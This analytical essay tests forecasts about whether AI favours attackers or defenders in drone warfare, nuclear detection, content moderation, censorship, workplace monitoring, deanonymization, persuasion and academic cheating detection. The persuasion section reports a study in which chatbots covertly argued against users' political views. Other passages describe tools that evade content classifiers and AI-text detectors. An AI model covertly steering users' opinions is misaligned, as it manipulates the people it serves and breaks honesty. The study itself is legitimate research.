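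In June 2026 Russia launched nearly 6,000 propeller drones of this kind. Ukraine intercepted about 92 percent of Russia's attack drones that month, according to Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News*, a trade publication. Ukraine's interception rate had risen slightly, but the number of drones that got past had grown from about 54 a month to more than 400. The two monthly counts aren't strictly comparable, because some drones miss even when nobody intercepts them, but that can't explain a gap this large.

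### Covering one more approach

Cunningham predicts that attackers gain when defenders can only watch the weak points, but he also expects AI to help a defender guard a perimeter. Both outcomes are possible in the invasion model. With four units on each side and ten points to defend, 0.8 units get through. If new tools reveal ten more places to attack, the defender's four units must cover 20 points, and 2.4 units get through. If the tools instead double both forces and the number of points stays at ten, nothing gets through. If the tools do both, 1.6 units get through, which is a fifth of the attacking force, the same share as at the start.

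Whether AI favors the attacker or the defender depends on the resources needed to cover each additional point, compared with how fast new points appear. A fence has a fixed length, so the defender benefits if AI reduces the resources needed to guard each stretch.

The defender also needs fewer units if they can move to meet an attack. In the model, it needs five because it has to station them before it knows where the attack will come. If it could see four attacking units coming and reach the same four points in time, two units would be enough. AI can help by detecting an attack earlier and sending the right units, but they still have to get there in time, which is hard when the attacker is a jet-powered drone.

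### Taking ground under drones

In Ukraine, drones have made it very dangerous to advance on the ground. The former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of Russian losses above 90 percent in June 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026). His later figure of 95 percent, reported in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), is a share of battlefield strikes, many of which hit equipment or nothing.

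The Ukrainian defense ministry counted 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January 1 and October 25, 2026, or roughly 30,000 a month. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) adds that each strike is on video and that a Ukrainian defense-technology agency checked it. That is better evidence than a bare claim, but a party to the war did the checking. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) describes the nearly 34,000 casualties in March as killed or irrecoverably wounded, though it can be hard to tell from a video how badly someone is hurt.

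Russian sources also describe a front where people can barely move. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* reports that Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers survive an average of 20 to 35 minutes after reaching certain parts of the front. The estimate applies only to the worst places, and it's hard to see how anyone could have measured it well.

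Drones explain only part of Russia's losses. Russia lost 2,980 troops on November 8, 2026, a one-day record. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging* (Rushton, 2026) cites a Ukrainian corps that partly blames Russian orders. Commanders with a fixed deadline for taking a place can't call off a failing attack. A more flexible army would presumably lose fewer people to the same drones.

It's also unclear how much of this is due to AI, because the ministry's count doesn't distinguish drones that a person steers all the way from drones that guide themselves. The clearest examples of autonomy come from air defense. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes Ukrainian interceptor drones with cameras and onboard computers. An operator launches one toward a Russian drone, and software guides it in the last stage of flight. This takes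 less skill than steering by hand and makes interceptors much more effective.

Attack drones are getting similar software. Russia has a jet-powered model that uses machine vision for targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, expects the drones' speed to force defenders to automate more. A drone at 600 kilometers an hour covers five kilometers in the 30 seconds that an officer might take to identify it and choose a weapon.

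### The price of stopping a drone

The defender's costs depend heavily on which weapon it uses. CSIS puts the price of a Shahed at $35,000. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones cost $2,000 to $4,000 and that, according to Ukrainian officials, they succeed more than 60 percent of the time. If each interceptor costs $3,000 and 60 percent succeed, the defender uses an average of 1.7 interceptors for each Shahed it destroys and spends $5,000 on them, one-seventh of the Shahed's price.

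A Patriot missile costs about $4 million. Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* reports that military protocol calls for firing at least two missiles at a target. Firing two at a Shahed drone costs about $8 million, nearly 230 times the drone's price.

These ratios leave out the value of the drone's target. Spending $8 million is sensible if it saves a radar worth more than $1 billion, and ORF Middle East reports that drones costing about $30,000 each disabled such a radar in the Gulf. A defender can also save money by letting some attacks through. Israel often does this when it expects a missile or drone to land on open ground, according to Middle East Eye.

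Even a rich defender can run out of missiles. In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iran attacked the Gulf states with drones and missiles. The United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones in eight days. Firing two Patriots at each would have taken 2,844 missiles, almost five years of production at CSIS's figure of 48 a month. The Emirates didn't do that, but Fox News reports an estimate by JINSA, an American security think tank, that they used roughly 75 percent of their Patriots. Bahrain may have used up to 87 percent. Some of those Patriots would have been fired at Iran's missiles, which cheap interceptor drones can't stop.

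Ukraine had faced the same problem earlier and turned to anti-aircraft guns, jamming and then interceptor drones. It built more than 100,000 of these interceptors in 2025. One model had shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds in 2026 when Euromaidan Press published *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026*. By December 2026, Ukraine was stopping 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi.

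Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. An interceptor drone has to chase and ram its target, which works against a Shahed flying at 185 kilometers an hour but rarely against a jet drone flying about three times as fast. Russia launched about 180 jet drones in 2025 and 2,730 in September 2026 alone. Ukraine stopped only about 55 percent of the September drones, so more than 1,200 got past that month. By early December, it was stopping 80 percent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

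One can estimate from these figures what Russia pays for each drone that gets past the defenses. The table uses CSIS's price for the Shahed and $100,000 for a jet drone, slightly less than Quwa's estimate for the Geran-4.

| Drone and date | Share stopped | Launched for each that gets past | Cost for each that gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed, to the end of 2024 | 90% | 10 | $350,000 |
| Shahed, December 2026 | 95% | 20 | $700,000 |
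| Jet drone, September 2026 | 55% | 2.2 | $220,000 |
| Jet drone, December 2026 | 80% | 5 | $500,000 |

Jet drones were a bargain for Russia in September. By December, Ukraine had more than doubled their effective price, though it was still lower than that of Shaheds. This comparison depends on what a jet drone costs. If each cost $150,000, the effective price in December would be $750,000, slightly more than that of Shaheds.

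Ukraine's improvement has also been expensive. F-16 fighters bring down 40 percent of the jet drones, but Drapatyi says the fighters' air-to-air missiles are in short supply. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost of downing one jet drone at between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. By late August, Ukraine was field-testing four faster interceptor drones, which it wants to build in the thousands. If they work, the defender's costs should fall again.

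A high interception rate doesn't necessarily make an attacker give up. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (2026), the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that ordinary Shaheds stop being worthwhile for Russia once Ukraine intercepts 70 to 80 percent. CSIS's figures suggest the threshold is higher. Even with about 90 percent of Shaheds failing, they were Russia's cheapest way to hit a target, at $350,000 per target struck compared with about $1 million for the most cost-effective missile.

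### Bombarding a country and taking its land

Analysts who think cheap autonomy favors attack mostly point to bombardment. In the Oman Observer's article, the analyst Horowitz argues that low-cost precision strike didn't exist when the United States developed most of its air defenses. The Gulf states' shrinking missile stocks support this view. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn says swarms could destroy air defenses and open the way for crewed aircraft. He also thinks leaders may start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk.

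The evidence favoring defense comes mainly from ground combat. The Ukrainian defense ministry credits drones with slowing Russian advances and making it harder for troops to approach Ukrainian positions. Kallenborn argues more generally that defensive weapons can be cheaper because they don't have to travel and their designers know where they will fight, and that a defender can arrange its own territory to confuse the attacker's machines. The cost argument works well for mines and guns that guard a road, but it is weaker in the air, where Ukraine now needs interceptors as fast as the jets they chase.

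Both groups can be right, because cheap drones can make it harder both to protect cities and to capture trenches. A bombardment can do great damage even if only one drone in ten gets through. An invasion that loses nine soldiers in ten has failed, and the survivors still have to hold the ground under drone attack.

Casualty counts don't measure how far the balance on the ground has moved. To calculate Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, we would need to compare what Russia spends on forces to take a given piece of territory with what Ukraine spends to hold it. The defender's advantage on the ground may also depend on the attacker still having to send people. Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots", and if machines could seize and hold a trench, the attacker could accept losses that would destroy any army of soldiers. Cunningham's table leaves open which side battles between robots would favor,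 and no evidence from Ukraine settles the question yet.

### Hiding and finding

A drone has to find its target before it can hit it. On November 13, 2026, Russian troops attacked toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk under fog. Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 soldiers that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). One day is weak evidence that fog hid the soldiers, but the count fell by more than a third even though an attack should have exposed more of them.

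Cunningham guesses that AI will help the side searching for camouflaged targets. One reason to agree is that software can combine data from many kinds of sensors. Ukraine's air-defense network uses radar, cameras, infrared sensors and microphones that recognize the sound of a Shahed's engine. A net that hides a tank from a camera may not hide its heat, so the hider has to evade every kind of sensor at once.

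Software that searches for targets has its own weaknesses. Kallenborn notes that a system trained on tanks in clear view on sunny days may miss one in snow or behind a tree, and an army can't collect training images for every place where it might fight. Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed ground vehicle, struggled in Syria to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away. Defenders must also correctly identify what they find. During Iran's attacks in March 2026, Kuwait's air defenses mistook three American F-15E fighters for enemy aircraft and shot them down. Russia exploits this difficulty by sending decoys along with its armed drones.

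AI can help forces avoid electronic detection as well as detect the enemy's signals. A drone that needs a pilot depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam and may be able to trace. A drone that can navigate and recognize its target on its own can operate without that link. The Swedish company Nordic Air Defence has demonstrated a radio-silent interceptor.

### Nuclear weapons that depend on hiding

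A country with nuclear weapons deters attack by convincing its enemies that it could retaliate even after a first strike. Submarines and missiles on trucks help because they are hard to find. If AI made them easy to find, an enemy might hope to destroy them all in one strike, and deterrence would weaken. Here the searching side, which Cunningham calls the defender, is the one that might start a war.

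Kallenborn describes how a network of underwater sensors, together with uncrewed vessels, aircraft and ordinary submarine hunters, might search the ocean until submarines had nowhere to hide. Kallenborn doubts it would be so simple, because someone would have to run this huge network, process its data and strike what it found.

The attacker also needs to be nearly certain of finding every submarine, because one survivor can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and an enemy has the same independent chance of locating each one at the moment of attack. If that chance is 50 percent, the chance of locating all four is 6 percent, and even if it is 90 percent, the chance of locating all four is only 66 percent. Assuming independence favors the defender, though. A breakthrough that revealed one submarine would probably reveal others of the same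 design, so the chance of finding all four could rise suddenly.

Missiles on trucks are easier to see than submarines, but their known positions soon go out of date. If a truck can drive at 40 kilometers an hour, then half an hour after a satellite photographs it, the truck could be anywhere within 20 kilometers, an area of about 1,250 square kilometers if the ground is open. Software that searches images in seconds would help an attacker only if satellites photographed the area often enough and a weapon could arrive in time. Continuous tracking would threaten the missiles much more than occasional photographs.

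Hiders can adapt to better detection. A navy can build quieter submarines, keep them in waters it controls, deploy decoys or destroy the sensors. An army can move its missiles more often, hide them in tunnels and build dummy launchers. These measures have a good chance of working because the hider only has to leave the enemy unsure. But a new submarine takes many years to build, and an enemy could improve its detection software much faster and in secret. Fear of detection could be dangerous even if detection doesn't work. A government that thinks it might lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to build more of them, or to plan to launch them sooner in a crisis.

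### Assassination by drone

Cunningham guesses that AI favors the attacker in assassination. A person who travels between home, work and public events is exposed in many places, and an assassin with a small drone can strike at the least protected one. Bodyguards can't control every rooftop and window within a drone's range.

The assassin also needs only one success. A front line that stops 95 percent of an invading force has held, but a security team that stops 95 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the team stops 99 percent, the chance is still 18 percent. Twenty drones would cost $60,000 at $3,000 each, the price of a Ukrainian interceptor.

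Few assassins in the past could have made 20 attempts, since they usually had to get close to the victim and risked capture or death each time. A drone lets the killer stay away, and a drone that could recognize faces wouldn't need a pilot during the attack. That would remove much of what deters assassins today.

In Ukraine, soldiers use small drones to hunt individual enemy soldiers, but armies supply the drones and explosives in bulk. A lone attacker in a peaceful city would have to obtain explosives and avoid the police while preparing. These obstacles would hinder a hostile government or a large criminal group less. Countries can protect their presidents with radar, jammers and interceptors wherever they go, but few could afford to do the same for every judge, journalist or local official whom someone might want to kill.

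## Content moderation, censorship and workplace monitoring

A social media platform can run software on every post, but whether this keeps banned material out depends largely on what the software can tell from the post alone. In a 2023 note on AI and online communication, Cunningham distinguished between internal and external properties. Anyone can judge an internal property from the item itself, such as whether a picture shows nudity. An external property depends on a fact outside the item, such as who wrote a text or whether a camera took a photo. He predicted that AI would let platforms and governments filter almost perfectly by internal properties, but that forgers would outpace them on external ones.

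### Searching for a post that passes

The prediction about internal properties can hold even though uploaders can use AI too, because a more accurate classifier takes more tries to evade. An uploader with an exact copy of the platform's classifier can make small changes to a banned picture, test each version on the copy and post the first one that passes. This takes ten tries on average if the classifier misses one version in ten, and a thousand if it misses one in a thousand. A perfect classifier would pass only versions that no longer showed what the rule bans, and those are useless to the uploader.

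Unless a classifier is perfect, the difficulty of evading it also depends on how much each try costs. If a better classifier forces uploaders to make ten times as many tries, but AI editing makes each try a hundred times cheaper, evasion costs a tenth of what it did before. Platforms have some protection against this. Few uploaders have an exact copy of the classifier, so most have to test their versions on the platform itself, where they can lose their accounts for failed attempts. Once moderators find a version that got through, they can also add it to a database and have software look for altered copies. Cunningham expected AI to make such copies easier to recognize.

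The same search favors the attacker when the property is external to the text, such as who wrote it, just as it favors the forger of a historical letter. If a platform wants to remove AI-written product reviews, a spammer can have the AI rewrite a review until the classifier accepts it, and the review is still fake. Detectors of AI-written essays have the same weakness.

The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) summarizes a discussion among the initiative's members, who include technology companies and human rights groups. They described a similar split, with AI moderation doing fairly well on nudity and much worse on misinformation and identity checks, which depend on outside facts. These were participants' impressions, not measurements, but they match the theory.

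### Banned posts at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly estimates the share of all views that go to posts breaking its rules. Between 2017 and 2022, its estimates for nudity, bullying, hate speech and graphic content each fell by a factor of two to five. Cunningham credited much of the decline to better classifiers and expected the decline to continue.

The prevalence of nudity on Facebook has continued to fall, from 0.10–0.11 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the drop to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. This is the best recent evidence for Cunningham's forecast. But Meta had announced in March, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If the AI that removes posts and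 the AI that counts the remaining ones make the same mistakes, the estimate will leave out posts that both miss.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook went the other way:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content; efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
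| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the early figures, and The Post Millennial quotes the company's explanation for the third quarter of 2025. Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but Meta never attributes a rise to uploaders getting better at evading its software. News, enforcement policy and measurement can all change the figure, so it is a poor guide to whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

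In January 2025, Meta stopped searching proactively for less severe violations, relying more on users to report them, and began requiring more confidence before removing a post. It took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Removals fell because Meta chose to act on less of what it could find, not because its software had become worse at recognizing hate speech.

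A platform makes this kind of choice whenever it sets a threshold for removing posts. A classifier scores each post, and a higher threshold means fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations. Before the change, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, and it says it then halved its mistakes in the United States. For ads, the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) describes internal documents showing that Meta's systems blocked an ad only when they calculated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud, so an ad rated 90 percent likely to be a scam could keep running.

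Meta's own figures suggest that the 2025 change did little harm. Bullying on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first quarter. SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that the changes also affected how Meta assesses violations, so the figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, looked at nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. The center found that hateful comments had quadrupled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). Both results could be right, because comments to politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and some comments that the center counts as hateful may now be within Meta's rules.

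Cunningham was right that platforms would need fewer human moderators. By June 2026, LLMs had taken over about half of Meta's review requests, and the company wanted to automate at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). Meta says its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 percent more violations.

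These gains are useful but far from near-perfect filtering. In mid-2026, about 9 percent of Facebook's removals and 8 percent of Instagram's were still mistakes. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees complain the new systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

### Accounts run by software

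Cunningham also predicted that platforms would no longer be able to recognize bots by their behavior, because AI can solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out and can imitate the way a person browses. He expected platforms to rely more on payments, identity documents and other proofs that are hard to fake, so he made no forecast about whether bots would become more common.

Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4 percent of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth, when it acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts. The estimate includes only fakes that Meta can recognize. If bots became good enough to fool the people and software doing the counting, the estimate could stay low while the actual share of fake accounts rose.

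When platforms judge accounts by their behavior, they also flag real people. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A Meta vice president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. A popular protest can produce a burst of activity that looks much like a bot network's, and the two are even harder to tell apart when organizers use AI tools for ordinary work.

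### Coded language

A post can break a rule in a way that its intended audience understands but that looks harmless to everyone else. Some people write "globalist" to mean "Jewish", and others use an eggplant emoji for its sexual meaning. After Facebook banned guns from its marketplace, sellers listed gun cases, and buyers understood that the case stood for a gun. When Facebook banned the cases, sellers listed gun stickers.

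Cunningham expected coded posts to become more common as software got better at catching plain violations, but he didn't expect them to replace every plain violation, because codes are hard to use with strangers. A gun seller needs strangers to understand the listing, and moderators can learn a code that strangers can work out. Using a code that only ten friends know is much safer, but it's useless for selling to the public.

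Platforms can also give their software more context, such as who posts in a group and how they usually talk. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says its newer systems recognize regional code words, slang and the changing meanings of emoji. In early tests, the systems caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If outside tests confirm this, coded language will protect uploaders for less time than it used to.

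The prevalence figures can't show whether coded posts have become more common, because reviewers who don't understand a code will count the post as harmless. A platform may also prefer to leave such posts up, because removing pictures of stickers or eggplants can make it look ridiculous and many people who post them don't intend a coded meaning.

### When the defender is a government

Governments have less reason to worry about looking ridiculous, so once their censors learn what a symbol means, they can ban every use of it, including innocent ones. China has suppressed mentions of Winnie the Pooh because critics use the character to mock Xi Jinping, and in 2022 Hong Kong police arrested protesters for holding blank sheets of paper.

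An imperfect filter is much more useful to a censor than to a business. Suppose people send 100 million messages a day, of which 1,000 criticize the government. A filter that catches 95 percent of the criticism and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else would stop 950 critical messages and about a million innocent ones. Few businesses could block that many of their customers' messages, but an authoritarian government might accept it. Cunningham expected AI to let governments classify every message as reliably as a person could, so misspellings and paraphrases would no longer get past them.

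Governments can also have platforms do the blocking. In the second half of 2024, Meta restricted 84.6 million items in particular countries to comply with local law. More than 84 million of them were in Indonesia, which requires automatic blocking of gambling content. The worldwide total fell to just over 27 million in the second half of 2025. One government can therefore obtain automated blocking on a very large scale. But these totals don't measure political censorship, and dissent is harder to recognize than gambling ads.

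Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion worried that governments could influence moderation less visibly by giving platforms standards that the platforms then build into their AI. Platforms can update an LLM's instructions quickly when a policy changes, which is convenient for them and for any government pressuring them. If a platform gave the same instruction to a thousand human moderators, some might object or tell a journalist.

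A more accurate censorship filter makes it harder to organize a protest or report a crime by the police. Filters also do harm when they make mistakes. Automated filters have removed evidence of human rights abuses because they couldn't distinguish it from violent propaganda. Free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned in a 2025 declaration, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship".

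### Leaks and idleness at work

Cunningham guesses that AI will help employers catch staff who leak information or avoid work. Detecting leaks is similar to detecting banned posts. Older software looks for marked files or particular phrases, so an employee can evade it by rewording a document, but an LLM can recognize the same business plan in different words. Employers can still inspect only what passes through their own systems, so this monitoring would miss someone who photographs a screen with a private phone or describes a meeting to a journalist in person.

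Monitoring for rare offenses also produces many false accusations. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 employees are leaking, and its software flags 90 percent of leakers and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag nine leakers and about 100 innocent people. The software still saves the company a great deal of work if it investigates everyone flagged carefully, but if it fires them all without investigating, more than nine in ten of those fired will be innocent.

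Idleness is harder to classify, and Cunningham's own distinction seems to count against his guess. Employers often judge effort from keystrokes, mouse movements or messages sent. Whether a person is working is an external property, because it is a fact outside those records. An AI agent could open documents, answer routine emails and type at a believable pace while the employee slept. Employers would do better to inspect the finished work, because its quality is largely an internal property. An employee who used AI to finish a day's work in an hour would also pass that inspection, though many employers wouldn't mind.

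AI may give employers a bigger advantage because software can read every message employees send, which no manager has time to do. An employee reporting a safety fraud to a regulator looks much like one selling trade secrets, since both are sending confidential documents to an outsider. Employees who know that software reads everything may also avoid discussing pay or a union, even if the software never flags them.

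### Identifying anonymous authors

Dissidents and whistleblowers who can't keep their writing from being monitored often try to hide their identities. AI has made this harder. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a way to link pseudonymous accounts to real people using only publicly available models. LLMs summarize what an account reveals about its owner, search for people who fit and rank the candidates. Older methods depended on structured data, whereas LLMs can use ordinary posts. AI companies would struggle to block this use of their models, because each step looks like a harmless request to summarize or search.

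The danger of being identified grows with each detail someone posts. If a person's hometown, profession and hobby each fit one person in a hundred, and the three are unrelated, together they narrow a million people down to one. Someone could reveal these details years apart, without writing a post that seemed risky.

Writing style can also reveal who wrote an anonymous text. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes a method that measures features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and readability, then has an LLM use them to judge whether two texts have the same author.

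Writers can use AI to defend against being identified by their writing style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined personal stories before and after three LLMs rewrote them. All three models moved the stories toward a similar style, with less variety than the originals. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) uses this effect deliberately, rewriting each text toward the average style of a group of similar writers so that less of the author's own style remains.

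Cunningham's theory predicts that writers should win the contest over style, since authorship is an external property and they can keep revising until nothing points to them. But rewriting doesn't remove the facts that make a whistleblower's report valuable, and perhaps only six people knew them. Writers also can't revise old posts that other people have copied, and investigators can search those copies with tools that didn't exist when the posts went online. AI is therefore likely to hurt someone who has posted for years under one pseudonym, though it may help someone who publishes a single rewritten document about something hundreds of colleagues knew.

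### Changing people's minds

Cunningham also forecast in 2023 that computer-generated content would not be "hyper-persuasive". He thought LLMs built like those of the time were unlikely to write anything more persuasive than a skilled person could. Here the persuader is the attacker, and the listener's own judgment may be the only defense.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against people with strong records and cash incentives. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1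 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Cunningham's forecast was wrong for text conversations because a campaign that uses AI also gets its speed, though he was arguably right about the quality of the writing.

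Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied. This fits Cunningham's broader theory, because the truth of a claim is an external property and someone in a chat sees only the text.

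Persuasion is much weaker when the persuader has to hide it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots quietly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

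One reason is that the chatbot had few openings to raise the topic. It did so in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. The researchers had even chosen a topic connected to work and money, and had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. The arguments that did reach people were brief and had much less effect than an open conversation.

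Users rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the effort easier to spot. Outsiders could also check for it by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. But Velez and colleagues tested only a restrained instruction added to existing models, and a company that trained its own model to persuade might sway users more at each opportunity.

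## Education: AI-written coursework and the ways schools check it

Teachers set coursework partly to give students practice and partly to find out what they can do. They rarely watch students do the work, so they have to judge ability from what students hand in. That made sense when few people could write a good essay without understanding the subject. Who wrote an essay is an external property, meaning that it depends on facts outside the text. Cunningham guesses that AI helps the student who cheats, on problem sets as well as essays.

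*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a New York University course on managing AI products. Students submitted well-argued analyses of their projects, but many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work when their teachers questioned them in class.

AI use is harder to detect in problem sets, because the correct solution to an equation is the same whoever solved it. Cheating can still show up in how students spend their time. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in a Stanford review from November 2026, describe a study of an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on practice problems written as text, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems.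 This suggests that some students had skipped the practice, but it doesn't show which ones.

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94 percent of 1,054 British undergraduates polled in December 2025 had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The most common use was asking for an explanation of a concept, which few teachers would call cheating. A quarter had included edited AI-written text in their work, and 12 percent had included it unedited, up from 3 percent two years earlier. The true figures could be higher, since students may be reluctant to admit this in a survey. A RAND survey cited by Stanford SCALE found that 54 percent of American middle and high school students used AI for school in 2025.

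### What detectors catch

In a 2023 trial at the University of Reading in England, markers without detection software flagged only 4 of 63 exam answers written by GPT-4, then a leading AI model. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), who describe the trial in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, used 33 fake student accounts to submit the answers to take-home psychology exams, alongside 1,134 submissions from real students. The researchers did not edit the text to disguise it, and the markers didn't know about the trial. The 59 unflagged answers earned grades about half a degree class higher, on average, than those of real students.

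Software is much better at this. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and on AI versions of the same passages. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two on 642 abstracts of academic papers and AI rewrites of them. All three tests included the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero:

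| Type of error | Test | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags human writing from before ChatGPT | Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 0.7% |
| | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Misses undisguised AI text | Jabarian and Imas | 1–3% | 0.3–3% |
| | Epoch AI | 0% | 1% |
| | Karr and colleagues | 3% | 15–16% |
| Misses AI text that imitates a particular author | Epoch AI | 10% | 11% |
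| Misses AI text after a rewriting tool has disguised it | Jabarian and Imas | near 0% on long passages | about 50% or more |
| | Karr and colleagues | 97% or more | 96% |

These tests included no student essays, but if such essays resemble the texts tested, a student who submits a chatbot's essay unchanged now runs a high risk of being caught. But disguising the text takes little effort. For the imitation test, Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. A student could do the same with five old essays. In scientific writing, both detectors missed about a quarter of the imitations.

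The tests gave conflicting results on rewriting tools, which companies sell as "humanizers". Pangram withstood one called StealthGPT in 2025 but failed almost completely against one called Undetectable AI in 2026. Since the tests used different tools and different kinds of text, we can't tell whether such tools have improved or whether one was always better. The worse result matters more to a school, because a cheat needs only one tool that works. Rewriting may lower the student's marks, though. The rewritten abstracts were longer and had a less varied vocabulary, and Karr and colleagues didn't check whether they still made sense.

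Detectors also can't tell who came up with the ideas in a text. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the prose of existing abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the results and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. These flags weren't exactly mistakes, because the model had been free to reword whole sentences, but the argument was still the author's. A student who works out an argument and asks AI to polish the English is therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write everything and then runs it through a good rewriting tool.

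### Honest students among the accused

The share of innocent people among those flagged depends on how many are guilty, as with software that looks for leaks at work. Suppose that a detector catches 95 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, and that a university runs it on 1,000 essays. The last row of the table shows what happens if every student who cheats uses a rewriting tool that cuts the catch rate to 4 percent, about the rate Karr and colleagues found.

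| AI-written essays | Catch rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 100 | 4% | 4 | 9 | 69% |

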